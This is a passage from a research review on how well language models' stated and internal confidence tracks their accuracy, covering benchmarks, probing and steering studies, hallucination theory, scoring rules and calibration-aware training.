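Karmakar and Chatterjee's results look more stable. All five small models they tested were heavily overconfident whether asked for a decimal between 0 and 1 or a percentage, and for four of them the gap between confidence and accuracy changed by less than 0.10. Ghosh and colleagues, who also tested small models, found almost no correlation between the confidence reported in different formats. The two results are compatible because the gap depends on a model's average confidence, while the correlation depends on how the model ranks its answers. A model that always reports between 90 and 100 percent will have a similar average in either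 format, even if it gives 100 to different answers each time.

Sometimes a model doesn't give a number. With one paraphrase of the question, fewer than 5% of Mistral 7B's replies on three of the five tests contained a confidence that Karmakar and Chatterjee's software could read. With three other wordings, the share ranged from 29% to 100%. An average over all the wordings would hide this variation, and the calibration error would describe only the readable replies.

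Small choices in scoring can have even larger effects. Karmakar and Chatterjee's software marked multiple-choice answers by their first character. When they asked the models to reason before answering, replies began with words such as "Let" or "First", and measured accuracy on the science exam fell from 71–90% to 10–20%. Searching the same replies for the final answer recovered nearly all of the loss. Missing this problem would have made the models look far more overconfident than they were.

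Confidence measured from token probabilities depends on a similar choice. A researcher can use the raw probability of the chosen letter or divide it by the total probability of all the valid letters, and the literature uses the same name for both methods. In the most extreme case, when Mistral 7B judged the tone of film reviews, the calibration error was 0.89 with the first method and 0.07 with the second.

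*Not One Belief* tested how conversation affects models' confidence, using dialogues in which someone repeated the question, agreed with the answer or contradicted it. Stated confidence changed mainly in Qwen2.5 7B, where it depended on the length of the conversation, not on new evidence. The probability that models assigned to "True", measured as Kadavath's team had done, hardly changed when someone repeated the question or agreed, but it changed after a contradiction. It still ranked right answers above wrong ones well.

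Asking a model to check its own answers can also have mixed effects. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) used five sets of factual questions, some of which require combining several facts. Self-checking reduced the paper's measure of overconfident wrong answers from 88.5 to 39.7, but calibration error only fell from 0.36 to 0.34. Confidence shifted from some answers to others but didn't match accuracy much better overall. Additional training reduced calibration error to 0.04.

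### Frontier models

DeepSeek Flash and Sonnet 5 are much stronger than the small open models, but they are not the strongest available. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and Huang, 2026) tested the stated confidence of 15 frontier models on 200 private multiple-choice questions. Its four categories are spatial reasoning, high-precision mathematics, looking up words, and questions whose answers nobody could know, so little of the test is factual recall.

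The most accurate model did not have the best confidence scores, and several models with reasonable accuracy had worse Brier scores than a random guesser that reports its true odds. With four options per question, such a guesser would always report 25% and score 0.19. A model that got 70% right but always claimed to be certain would score 0.30, which is worse. A bad Brier score alone doesn't show whether the problem is calibration or discrimination.

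The largest current comparison for recall is *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which the testing company Artificial Analysis launched in October 2026. According to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, it has 3,000 open questions on subjects including law, health, business, science and software. Models either answer or decline, without giving a number for their confidence, and the net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Answering raises a model's expected score only if its chance of being right is above one half, so a good score requires both knowledge and some way of telling when it doesn't know the answer.

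When Artificial Analysis (2025) introduced the first version in November 2025, even the best models scored only slightly above zero. Gemini 3 Pro then took the lead because it answered more questions correctly, not because it declined more often. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported that the model gave wrong answers to 88% of the questions it failed to get right, instead of declining to answer. Artificial Analysis calls this share the hallucination rate.

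By the autumn of 2026, Artificial Analysis ranked GPT-6 Astra first on the original version with a net score of 44, one point above Claude Fable 5.1. The company then removed the questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. On the revised test, Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Fable 5.1 with 46. Models do about equally well on the public and private questions, so leaked questions probably don't explain the scores.

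Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy of any model, 68%. Its net score of 46 implies that it answered about 22% of the questions wrongly and declined or partly answered only the remaining 10%. Gemini 4 Carbon's hallucination rate of 11%, together with its net score, implies that it answered about 59% correctly and only about 5% wrongly. When the models gave full answers, Fable 5.1 was right about 76% of the time and Carbon about 93%.

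Carbon must have declined mainly questions that it would have got wrong. If it had declined questions at random, it would have got about 93% of those right as well, and it would know far more than any other model on the test, which is hard to believe when the highest accuracy is 68%. This is good evidence of discrimination, since a model that was only more cautious would be no better at recognising its errors. The scores don't measure how many right answers Carbon withheld, or what probability it would have given to the answers it offered.

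The hallucination rate by itself can mislead, because a model that declined every question would have a rate of zero and be useless. MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, had the lowest rate on the original test, at 1%. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate on the revised test, at 4%, which can also mislead if reported without the model's accuracy.

*Honesty & Hallucinations*, Anthropic's summary of its own test results for Claude Mythos Preview, describes a set of hard factual questions written by people. The model got 60% right and said it was unsure about 13%, so it was wrong on about 27%. When it committed to an answer, it was right 69% of the time.

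Mythos 5.1, a later model, declines factual questions less often than Mythos 5. Anthropic reports that it gives more right answers and more wrong ones, with a slightly lower net score. If the two models know about the same amount, the additional answers were right a little less than half the time, which makes them about as good as declining under this scoring. Mythos 5 would be the better choice for someone who would lose much more from a wrong answer than from no answer, even though the net scores are nearly the same.

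## Measurements of confidence inside language models

Users see only a model's output, but researchers who can download its weights can also record its internal activations. In small models, these activations often predict mistakes better than the model's stated confidence does. On 1,000 trivia questions, Gemma 3 4B's stated confidence had an AUROC of only 0.55, according to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*. Probes trained on the same model's activations scored between 0.62 and 0.84, depending on the layer and token used.

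The model may therefore contain a useful estimate of its own accuracy that it does not report. But a probe could also do well by detecting the kinds of questions the model usually gets wrong, even if nothing in the model estimates whether its answer is right.

### How a probe works

Following the usual steps, Ghosh and colleagues gave a small Qwen2.5 model 500 questions of one kind and recorded its activations at the last token of each prompt, before it answered. They fitted a logistic regression on 60% of the questions. This method learns a weight for each number in the activations, adds up the weighted numbers and converts the total into a probability. They then tested whether this probe could predict disagreement among the model's sampled answers to other questions.

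Several checks guard against misleading probe results. A probe trained on randomly shuffled labels should fail. A probe that reads the last token's representation before the first layer should also fail, because no information about the question has reached that token yet. Recording also has to stop before the model answers. An early version of Ghosh and colleagues' software kept recording, so the answers leaked into the data.

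Another check is to train a classifier on only the words of the question. If it predicts the model's mistakes as well as the probe does, the probe may have learned to detect little more than the question's topic. *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (2025) gives the example of a model that does badly on history questions but answers those about Abraham Lincoln correctly. A probe that has only learned to recognise history questions will wrongly predict mistakes about Lincoln.

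Probes also learn from hundreds of answers marked right or wrong, and this alone can make them better calibrated than the model. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* compares a probe with the stated confidence of a model that forecasts events. The two were about equally good at telling right forecasts from wrong ones, with AUROCs of 0.756 and 0.758, but the probe's calibration error was 0.044 and the model's was 0.093. Forecasts that the model gave with 93% confidence came true only 70% of the time, and the probe had learned to correct for this overconfidence.

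Even a probe that passes every check doesn't show that the model uses the information. A model has to represent a question's topic to answer the question, so researchers can use a probe to find the topic in the activations and predict mistakes from it, even if the topic doesn't affect the model's confidence. To learn what the model uses, researchers change the activations and see whether the output changes. In a common method called steering, they subtract the average activations for low-confidence cases from the average for high-confidence cases, then add the difference to the model's activations as it processes new questions.

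### Familiar and unfamiliar names

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for signs that a model recognises a name. They asked Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks the model's activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once.

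Some features were active almost only for known names, and others almost only for unknown ones. In the smaller model, one feature was active for Michael Jordan, LeBron James and the film *12 Angry Men*. Another was active for "Michael Joordan", "20 Angry Men" and a non-existent player called Wilson Brown.

Changing these features affected whether the model answered. The chat version of the smaller model declined some of 100 questions about unknown names. It declined almost all of them when Ferrando and colleagues strengthened the unknown-name feature, and far fewer when they removed that feature's direction from the weights. Strengthening the unknown-name feature also made the model decline a question about a famous player, while strengthening the known-name feature made it invent an answer about Wilson Brown. The effects were weaker in the larger model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

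The features came from the base model, which had not yet learned to decline questions, so post-training seems to have connected an existing signal to the new response of declining. The unknown-name feature also affects recall. When it is strong, the attention heads that normally carry facts from a name to the end of the prompt attend less to the name.

Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, declines to answer by default. Researchers who traced its computations in 2025 found "can't answer" features that seem to activate whenever a user asks a question. If a user asks which sport Michael Jordan plays, features for known names suppress the "can't answer" features, and the model answers "Basketball". The name Michael Batkin is unfamiliar and doesn't trigger this suppression, so the model apologises and says it has no record of him. When the researchers artificially activated the known-name features,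 the model named a seemingly random sport for Batkin, in one case chess.

This mechanism can fail when a name is familiar but the relevant fact is missing. When a user asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he didn't write. The known-name features were weakly active, apparently enough to switch off the default refusal. When the researchers suppressed these features strongly enough, the model declined instead. People made a similar mistake in Chandler's experiments, where a familiar scene made them more confident without helping them choose the right picture.

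The evidence for the default refusal comes from a few prompts, and the researchers had to change the features by much more than they normally vary. Strengthening the unfamiliar-name features alone didn't make the model decline the question about Jordan, so other parts of the model must also contribute.

Recognising a name is also weak evidence that a particular fact is right. Ferrando and colleagues found a different feature, in another small Gemma model, whose activity just before an answer separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.73. In ordinary text, this feature is active on passages about undisclosed information, such as a fire whose cause is still under investigation.

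### Whether confidence controls declining

In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) tested whether models use confidence to decide when to answer. They turned SimpleQA's factual questions into four-option multiple-choice questions and ran the experiment in four phases.

In the first phase, models had to answer all 1,000 questions. GPT-4o got 64% right. The researchers calculated its confidence from the token probability of the option it chose, after rescaling the probabilities using a separate set of questions.

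In the second phase, a fifth option let the models decline, and GPT-4o declined 57% of the questions. Its confidence from the first phase helped predict which ones. Ten extra percentage points of confidence lowered the chance of declining by about 12 points, and GPT-4o was as likely to answer as to decline when its confidence was 77%. Confidence had about ten times the effect of the question's difficulty, its wording, or how easily a search could find relevant text.

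The third phase used steering, which requires access to the model's activations, so the researchers switched to Gemma 3 27B. Without steering, the model declined to answer 28% of the questions. The strongest steering towards low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and the strongest steering towards high confidence lowered it to 7.0%.

In the fourth phase, the researchers told models to decline whenever their confidence fell below a threshold, which they varied from 0 to 100%. GPT-4o declined more often as the threshold rose, and its own confidence had about as large an effect as the threshold did. But when its confidence was 80%, it should have answered at any threshold below 80%, and it was already declining half the time at a threshold of about 46%.

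#### What the steering changed

The third phase gives strong evidence that something in Gemma's activations controls whether it answers, but it is less clear that this is confidence. The researchers found the steering direction by comparing questions on which the model strongly preferred an answer to the decline option (option 5) with questions on which it had only a slight preference. The direction may therefore partly represent a preference for answering over declining.

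Kumaran and colleagues estimate that 67% of the effect came from confidence shifting away from declining and towards the real answers, and 26% from a change in how the model turned confidence into a decision. The 67% figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because the measure of the shift includes the probability of the decline option, and the model declines whenever that option has the highest probability. A change in the measure is therefore nearly the same as a change in the decision.

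The prompt also included a warning that some questions might have no correct option, although every question had one. A model might therefore have declined to answer because none of the options seemed right, which is not quite the same as having low confidence in its choice.

#### How well the models used their confidence

When GPT-4o could decline to answer, 69% of its answers were correct, only five percentage points more than when it had to answer every question. Yet its token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.90 on the questions used for rescaling. If they distinguished right answers from wrong ones equally well on the main questions, GPT-4o could have answered only the 43% of questions on which it was most confident and got at least 81% of them right.

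Gemma's activations just before an answer held less information about whether the answer was right, separating right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.59. Kumaran and colleagues found no sign that Gemma's decisions used any other information about accuracy. An internal signal can therefore strongly affect what a model does even when the signal is a poor guide to accuracy.

### Where the stated number comes from

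In a separate study of how Gemma 3 27B produces a confidence rating, Kumaran and colleagues found that the model assesses an answer as soon as the answer ends, then retrieves that assessment when it has to state a rating. Steering at the line break just after the answer changed the rating most in layers 21 to 25. Steering at the point where the rating was due worked best in layers 30 to 35, as we would expect if the information moved from the line break to that later point.

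The researchers also copied the activations at the line break from a question with a low-confidence answer to one with a high-confidence answer. The rating for the second answer fell, although the question and answer hadn't changed. Activations at the line break predicted the rating better than token probabilities alone did, so the rating reflects more than how probable the model's words were.

Steering just before the answer had no such effect on the rating. In the multiple-choice study, however, a probe of Gemma's activations at that point explained 39% of the variation in the model's stated confidence. The two experiments used different kinds of question, but together they suggest that a probe can detect a signal at a point where the model doesn't use it to produce the rating.

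#### Separate directions for accuracy and stated confidence

In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) try to explain why small models state their confidence so poorly. They tested models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on mathematics, general knowledge and trivia. One probe predicted how often a model would get a question right in 50 attempts, and another predicted the confidence it would state. In Qwen2.5 7B, the first probe explained up to 55% of the variation on new questions, and the second up to 85%.

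Each probe's weights define a direction in the space of activations. Miao and Ungar compared the two directions using cosine similarity, which is 1 when directions are identical and 0 when they are at right angles. The similarity stayed below 0.04 in every layer. They conclude that the model has information about its accuracy but doesn't use that information when stating its confidence.

Two probes can point in different directions and still give related predictions, so Miao and Ungar made further checks. When they removed the ten directions that best predicted stated confidence, the accuracy probe kept 72% to 96% of its explanatory power. The highest correlation they found between the two sets of directions was 0.40. The signals are therefore largely separate but not completely unrelated.

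Steering along the confidence direction changed the confidence the models stated. Llama 3.1 8B's average on trivia questions was 48%, and steering moved it as low as 18% and as high as 88%. Miao and Ungar had found this direction by telling the models to be cautious or to trust their reasoning, so it may partly reflect compliance with those instructions. They then used the accuracy probe to decide how far to steer each answer, which reduced the three models' calibration errors on mathematics problems from 0.15–0.36 to 0.03–0.11.

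They also report that the accuracy and confidence directions oppose each other when a single prompt asks for both a rating and a solution, with a cosine similarity as low as −0.63. They attribute this to reasoning that interferes with the rating. But the prompt asked for the rating first, and the activations came from the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning. The result may instead depend on how the combined request changes the model's activations.

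#### Components that raise confidence in wrong answers

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, looked for the parts of a model that make it too confident when it is wrong. They asked Qwen2.5 3B and Llama 3.2 3B for an answer and then for a confidence from 0 to 99. They then replaced each wrong answer with the right one before asking for the confidence, and selected the cases where this made the model much *less* confident. They compared the two versions to trace which connections had kept confidence high in the wrong answer.

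Largely the same components, mainly in the middle and later layers, were responsible for the models' preference for high numbers over low ones across three sets of questions. Removing 3,000 connections, fewer than 0.6% of the total, eliminated 74% to 79% of that preference.

These components don't seem to detect whether an answer is true. Zhao and colleagues replaced Qwen's wrong answers, such as its claim that Henry Feilden was an architect, in four ways and measured how much the model's preference for high numbers changed. This preference, the difference between the raw scores for high and low numbers, averaged about 10 before any replacement.

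| Replacement | Example | Average change in preference |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | politician | −8.5 |
| Right answer in other words | political leader | −8.2 |
| Plausible wrong answer | priest | −7.7 |
| Unrelated phrase of similar length | board game | −8.7 |

Confidence fell by a similar amount whatever replaced the model's own answer, so in these cases the model was confident because the answer was the one it had given. Zhao and colleagues had selected cases where the right answer lowered confidence, so the result doesn't show that models are generally less confident in right answers than in wrong ones. In other cases the right answer raised confidence, and different components were responsible.

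Weakening the components greatly improved calibration. On PopQA, a set of factual questions about well-known and obscure subjects, steering reduced Llama's calibration error from 0.57 to 0.02. But ordinary relabelling of the stated numbers did slightly better, with an error of 0.008 on half the questions.

Llama's calibration could improve without Llama getting better at identifying its errors. When Zhao and colleagues increased the steering from a moderate level to a slightly higher one, calibration error fell from 0.063 to 0.020, but the Brier score worsened from 0.146 to 0.161, so Llama's ratings probably became worse at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. The stronger steering seems to have brought average confidence closer to accuracy partly by making the ratings less informative.

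### Hidden knowledge or a question that looks hard

Miao and Ungar describe poor stated confidence as a failure to read out information that the model already has. Their accuracy probe reads the model's activations before it answers, so the probe can't distinguish a right answer from a wrong one to the same question. It can predict only how often the model will get that question right, and it may do that from the topic or wording alone.

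Ghosh and colleagues' results support this concern. In their eleven comparisons on factual recall, the classifier that used only a question's words averaged an AUROC of 0.81, compared with 0.78 for probes at the earliest layer where they worked. There is little reason to think that the probes at that layer, usually the first or second, had found anything about the model's recall.

Probes in later layers did better. The best layer averaged 0.88 and beat the word classifier in all eleven comparisons. Some of this lead may come from choosing the best of 21 layers on the same questions used for the comparison, but the result suggests that the activations contain information that the wording does not. *FactCheckmate* (2024) provides stronger evidence. Its classifier predicted mistakes from activations with more than 70% accuracy, while a classifier given only the questions was right about half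 the time, no better than guessing.

How much a classifier can learn from the wording of questions probably depends on which questions are in the test. If many ask for people's occupations and many ask for films' directors, the classifier can learn which type the model tends to get wrong. The wording would help it less if the questions varied more or if a researcher had balanced the easy and hard types.

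*Masked by Consensus* (2026) describes a stricter comparison, in which a second probe predicts the first model's mistakes from the activations of a different model that has processed the same question. Both models can represent the topic and how well known a person is, but only the first contains information about whether its own recall succeeded. If the second probe is as accurate as the original, the original's accuracy is not evidence of self-knowledge.

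Researchers can also remove differences in difficulty by comparing right and wrong answers to the same question. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) does this for models that pass information through the same layers repeatedly. Early in the reasoning, the activations added little to predictions of which answers were right across questions once the researcher accounted for difficulty, but they still separated right answers from wrong ones to the same question. These questions required extended reasoning, so the result may not apply to recall.

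This comparison is less informative for recall because a small model tends to get a given question consistently right or wrong. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Gemma 3 4B answered 2,000 trivia questions ten times each. It was right every time on 48% of them and wrong every time on 36%. A probe that accurately predicted how hard each question was *for this model* would therefore also predict nearly all its mistakes. The main issue is whether the probe predicts difficulty from surface features of the question or from the model's attempt to recall the answer.

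The evidence from early layers favours an explanation based on how the question looks, while the better results from later layers suggest that recall contributes too. Either way, small models' stated confidence leaves out useful information. Gemma 3 4B gave close to the maximum confidence on 98% of its trivia answers, so its stated confidence didn't show which questions were hard.

The gap between stated confidence and probe readings may be much smaller in larger models. The measurements here come mostly from models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, and the largest model whose activations were used had 27 billion. In Meyer and colleagues' tests, the stated confidence of DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 separated right answers from wrong ones so well that a probe could improve on it only slightly.

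## Theory and training: why stated confidence departs from accuracy

The activations of small models often predict mistakes that the models' stated confidence does not reflect. Their training helps explain this. In the first stage, pretraining, a model learns to predict text, which tends to give it well-calibrated probabilities of what people write. Post-training then teaches it to give useful answers, but often rewards right answers without rewarding honest estimates of how likely they are to be right.

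### What predicting text rewards

During pretraining, the model gives every possible next token a probability. Its penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. Suppose a sentence about Australia's capital continues with "Canberra" in 70% of the training texts and with "Sydney" in 30%. If the model gives "Canberra" probability q and "Sydney" the rest, its average penalty is −0.7 log q − 0.3 log(1 − q). This is lowest at q = 0.7, where it equals 0.61 (with natural logarithms). A model that gave "Canberra" 90% would have an average penalty of 0.76.

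*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) applies similar reasoning to whole statements. If a model gave its more likely statements too much probability as a group, scaling those probabilities down would reduce the training penalty. A model trained to a minimum of that penalty should therefore have little error of this kind.

The same rule leads to wrong answers when the texts are wrong. If 70% of them said "Sydney", the best possible predictor would give "Sydney" a probability of 70%. That would be perfectly calibrated to what people write, even though the capital is Canberra, and more training on the same texts wouldn't help. Koriat found that people, too, are more confident in popular answers, whether or not those answers are right. Kalai and colleagues discuss repeated errors only briefly, but they cite several studies in which models reproduced mistakes from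 their training data. They add that post-training reduces some of these errors, such as common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

Stated confidence is further removed from the facts than token probability is. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) points out that a model learns how people express confidence, which is different from learning how often they are right. An obituary gives a date of birth without hedging, even if nobody checked it, and a model that imitates obituaries will do the same. The paper also argues that language models have no natural way to decline a question. That may be true after pretraining, but many models learn to decline in post-training.

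### Common facts and rare ones

Models are more likely to recall a fact correctly if their training texts mention it often. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) measured this at six points in the training of OLMo, a model with public training data. The chance of correct recall rose roughly with the logarithm of a fact's frequency, so going from 10 mentions to 100 helped about as much as going from 100 to 1,000. The relationship appeared early in training, grew stronger later and held across languages.

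Frequency can link confidence to accuracy. A model will give a high probability to a continuation that appears many times in its training data, and that continuation will usually be true unless many texts repeat the same mistake.

#### Facts that appear only once

Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. They argue that text prediction leads to such errors even if the training texts contain no mistakes.

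Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work one out from others. Suppose that 20% of the birthday statements in the training texts are about people whose birthdays appear there only once. A method that goes back to Alan Turing uses the share of items seen exactly once to estimate the chance that the next item will be new. About 20% of further birthday statements would then be about people whose birthdays the model has never seen. A model that matches the distribution of text must give dates for such people about that often, and each guess has a 364 in 365 chance of being wrong. It will therefore get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

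The exact theorem subtracts three terms from the 20%. The first, for lucky guesses, is 2/364, or about 0.5 percentage points. The second, for chance variation in the training data, is also about 0.5 points with a billion training examples. The third is the model's miscalibration. The minimum error rate is therefore about 19% minus miscalibration.

A more general theorem shows that a model's rate of false statements must be at least about twice its error rate when it judges whether statements are true. Half the statements it judges are true ones from the training distribution, and half are random errors. The model accepts a statement if it gives it a probability above 1/E, where E is the number of possible errors. For an unknown birthday, a model with no information gives each date a probability of 1/365. This is just below the threshold of 1/364, so the model rejects every date and misjudges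 all the true statements, which are half of those it judges. The theorem then gives a minimum rate of false statements of 363/364, and the actual rate is 364/365.

#### What the argument assumes

The birthday theorem assumes error-free training texts, facts without any pattern, one way of writing each fact, and questions that follow the same distribution as the texts. Allowing errors in the texts would probably increase the number of errors the model makes. *Innovation* (2026) points out that the earlier framework on which this work builds defines a fact as any statement that the document distribution contains. In that framework, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates only when it produces statements absent from Wikipedia, so repeating a false claim from Wikipedia doesn't count as a hallucination.

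The theorem also depends on calibration, in a different sense from the calibration of stated confidence. A model is miscalibrated in this sense if it produces some statements much more or less often than they occur in the training distribution. A program that looked up birthdays in a database and otherwise said "I don't know" would never be wrong, but it would be miscalibrated because it would give that answer far more often than the phrase appears in ordinary text. Kalai and colleagues therefore say that hallucination is inevitable only for pretrained models that have had no further training.

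The share of facts seen once is a minimum for the error rate, which can be much higher. Academic references usually appear in many places, yet models have often invented references. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does.

The theorem explains errors better than it explains confidence in them. A calibrated model that guesses a birthday gives its guess a token probability of only about 1/365. Token probabilities or agreement across repeated samples could therefore reveal the guess, but neither would reveal an error that many texts repeat.

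#### Testing the theory

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the theory by controlling how often each fact appeared in training. They began with simple models that chose each item based on the one before it, and trained them on 10,000 statements about films. As the share of facts seen only once rose from 0 to 100%, the share of false statements the models produced rose from about 0 to about 50%. When every fact is seen only once, the theory's minimum for the share of false statements is one minus miscalibration, so miscalibration in that case must have been at least about 0.5.

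They then trained four small language models on invented biographies. Near the end of T5-small's training, they repeated 5% of the biographies ten times, which cut its false statements by about 40%. The repetition also made the model more miscalibrated, because it now favoured the repeated biographies. The result supports the theory's claim that a model can make fewer errors by departing from the distribution of its training data.

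The method may be unreliable, though. Late repetition made two GPT-2 models produce more false statements, while early repetition reduced them by 8–10%. Miao and Kearns also warn that a model may bring up the repeated facts too often.

### Why guessing pays

Post-training can teach a model to decline instead of guessing, but many tests discourage this. Suppose a right answer scores one point, and a wrong answer or "I don't know" scores zero. A model with a probability p of being right scores p points on average if it answers and none if it declines, so guessing raises its average score even when p is 1%.

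A penalty for wrong answers changes this. If a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, the expected score from answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t).

The expected score from answering is above zero when p(1 − t) is greater than (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p > t. At t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. A model with an 80% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points and should answer. At 70%, the expected score is 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2 points, so the model should decline. The table gives the expected score from answering under several penalties.

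| Chance of being right | No penalty (t = 0) | Penalty 1 (t = 0.5) | Penalty 3 (t = 0.75) | Penalty 9 (t = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.40 | −0.20 | −1.40 | −5.00 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave it partial credit, but possibly less than it gave a fair answer with factual errors.

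Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) show in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that penalising errors can reverse a ranking of models. On SimpleQA's factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and declined the rest. o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy alone, but with a penalty of one point per error it would score −56 against GPT-5-mini's −5.

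When the researchers told GPT-5-mini to make its best guess, it answered nearly every question and got 21.8% right. The additional answers were therefore right only about 9% of the time, compared with 43% for the answers it gave without that instruction. It had mostly declined questions it would have got wrong, but scoring by accuracy alone had penalized it for declining them.

The researchers also told four frontier models of the time, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, how much credit they would get for declining, which is equivalent to stating a penalty. The models declined more often as the penalty rose, but at penalties of 3 and 9 all four still scored below zero, so they would have done better to decline every question.

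This shows that the models were overconfident and that ordinary scoring rewards guessing, but not how much of the overconfidence comes from developers pursuing benchmark scores. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a talk on the 2025 paper he co-wrote, Vempala calls the work "entirely theoretical". Training rewards can create the same incentive to guess, and they affect a model more directly than leaderboards do.

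### Scores that reward an honest number

A penalty for wrong answers rewards a model for knowing whether its chance of being right is above a threshold. To reward an honest probability, the score has to depend on the number the model states. The Brier score does this. If the model states a confidence q and its answer has a probability p of being right, the expected score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

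The last term doesn't depend on q, and the squared difference is zero only when q = p. Lower scores are better, so the model does best by stating the true probability. If p is 0.7, stating 70% gives an expected score of 0.21, stating 50% gives 0.25, and stating 100% gives 0.30.

Other reasonable-looking scores don't have this property. One example is the distance between confidence and outcome, without squaring it. At p = 0.7, stating 70% would give an expected score of 0.42, while claiming certainty would give 0.30. Since lower scores are better, training with this score would teach a model to exaggerate its confidence.

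Each answer is either right or wrong, so the stated confidence p has to reflect the information the model has. If seven in ten answers that the model can't distinguish from one another are right, 70% is the best confidence it can state for each. If the model can't distinguish some false beliefs from true ones, training it with a score that rewards honest confidence won't change that.

### How post-training changes calibration

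Reinforcement learning, a common part of post-training, has a model try out answers and makes those that earn a high reward more likely. Kalai and colleagues reprint an early example of its effect, a figure from OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4. According to the figure, the model's token probabilities on multiple-choice questions were well calibrated after pretraining but much less so after reinforcement learning.

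Rewarding a model only for correctness can make its confidence exceed its accuracy. Suppose a model's information favours one answer over another by 60% to 40%. If it gave each answer in proportion, it would be right 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of the time. If it always gave the first answer, it would be right 60% of the time, so training pushes it towards always giving that answer. Its token probability and sampling agreement would then approach 100%, although its accuracy would be only 60%. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) notes that such training can concentrate most of a model's probability on a single output.

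Other kinds of post-training have different effects. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) measured confidence in the meaning of an answer instead of its exact wording. Nearly all the pretrained models it tested were well calibrated when they answered immediately, including models with fewer than a billion parameters. Among three versions of Mistral 7B, the pretrained version and one trained to imitate example answers were better calibrated than one that had also learned from people's preferences between pairs of answers. Pretraining and imitation use the same kind of penalty, which favors accurate probabilities, but the preference method doesn't use that kind of penalty.

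*Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (2025) found, by contrast, that training open models to imitate examples of instructions and answers made them overconfident on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, whichever dataset the developers had used. The two papers used different models and questions, so both may be right. The second paper also reduced the overconfidence, with almost no loss of accuracy, by training models to give the example's next token a probability slightly below 100%.

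Reasoning before answering can also worsen calibration. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, pretrained models were well calibrated on mathematics when they answered immediately but poorly calibrated when they reasoned first. A model's reasoning may commit it to an answer before it writes that answer, even if another attempt would have led to a different one.

### Training models to state honest confidence

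In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) added the Brier score to the reward in reinforcement learning. Their model reasons, gives an answer, analyses its uncertainty and states a confidence between 0 and 1. The reward is 1 for a right answer or 0 for a wrong one, minus the squared difference between that number and the stated confidence.

Both parts of the reward are necessary. With the Brier score alone, a model could get a perfect score by giving answers that were certain to be wrong and stating 0% confidence. With both parts, a model that states its true chance p of being right scores an average of p − p(1 − p) = p² points. This rises with p, so the model scores highest on average by giving the answer most likely to be right.

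The logarithmic penalty from pretraining also rewards honest probabilities, but when it is combined with a point for a correct answer, a deliberately wrong answer can score higher than an honest attempt. A model that has a 50% chance of being right and states 50% confidence would average 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 points. It would score zero by giving an answer certain to be wrong and stating 0% confidence.

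Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the relevant paragraphs so the model often lacked the information it needed. They then tested it on six other question sets covering trivia, hard factual questions, science, common sense and mathematics. The table compares their trained model with the pretrained model, ordinary reinforcement learning, and a second model trained to judge the first one's answers.

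| Training | HotpotQA: accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC | Six other tests: accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Reward for right answers | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Same, with a separate judge | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Reward with Brier score | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

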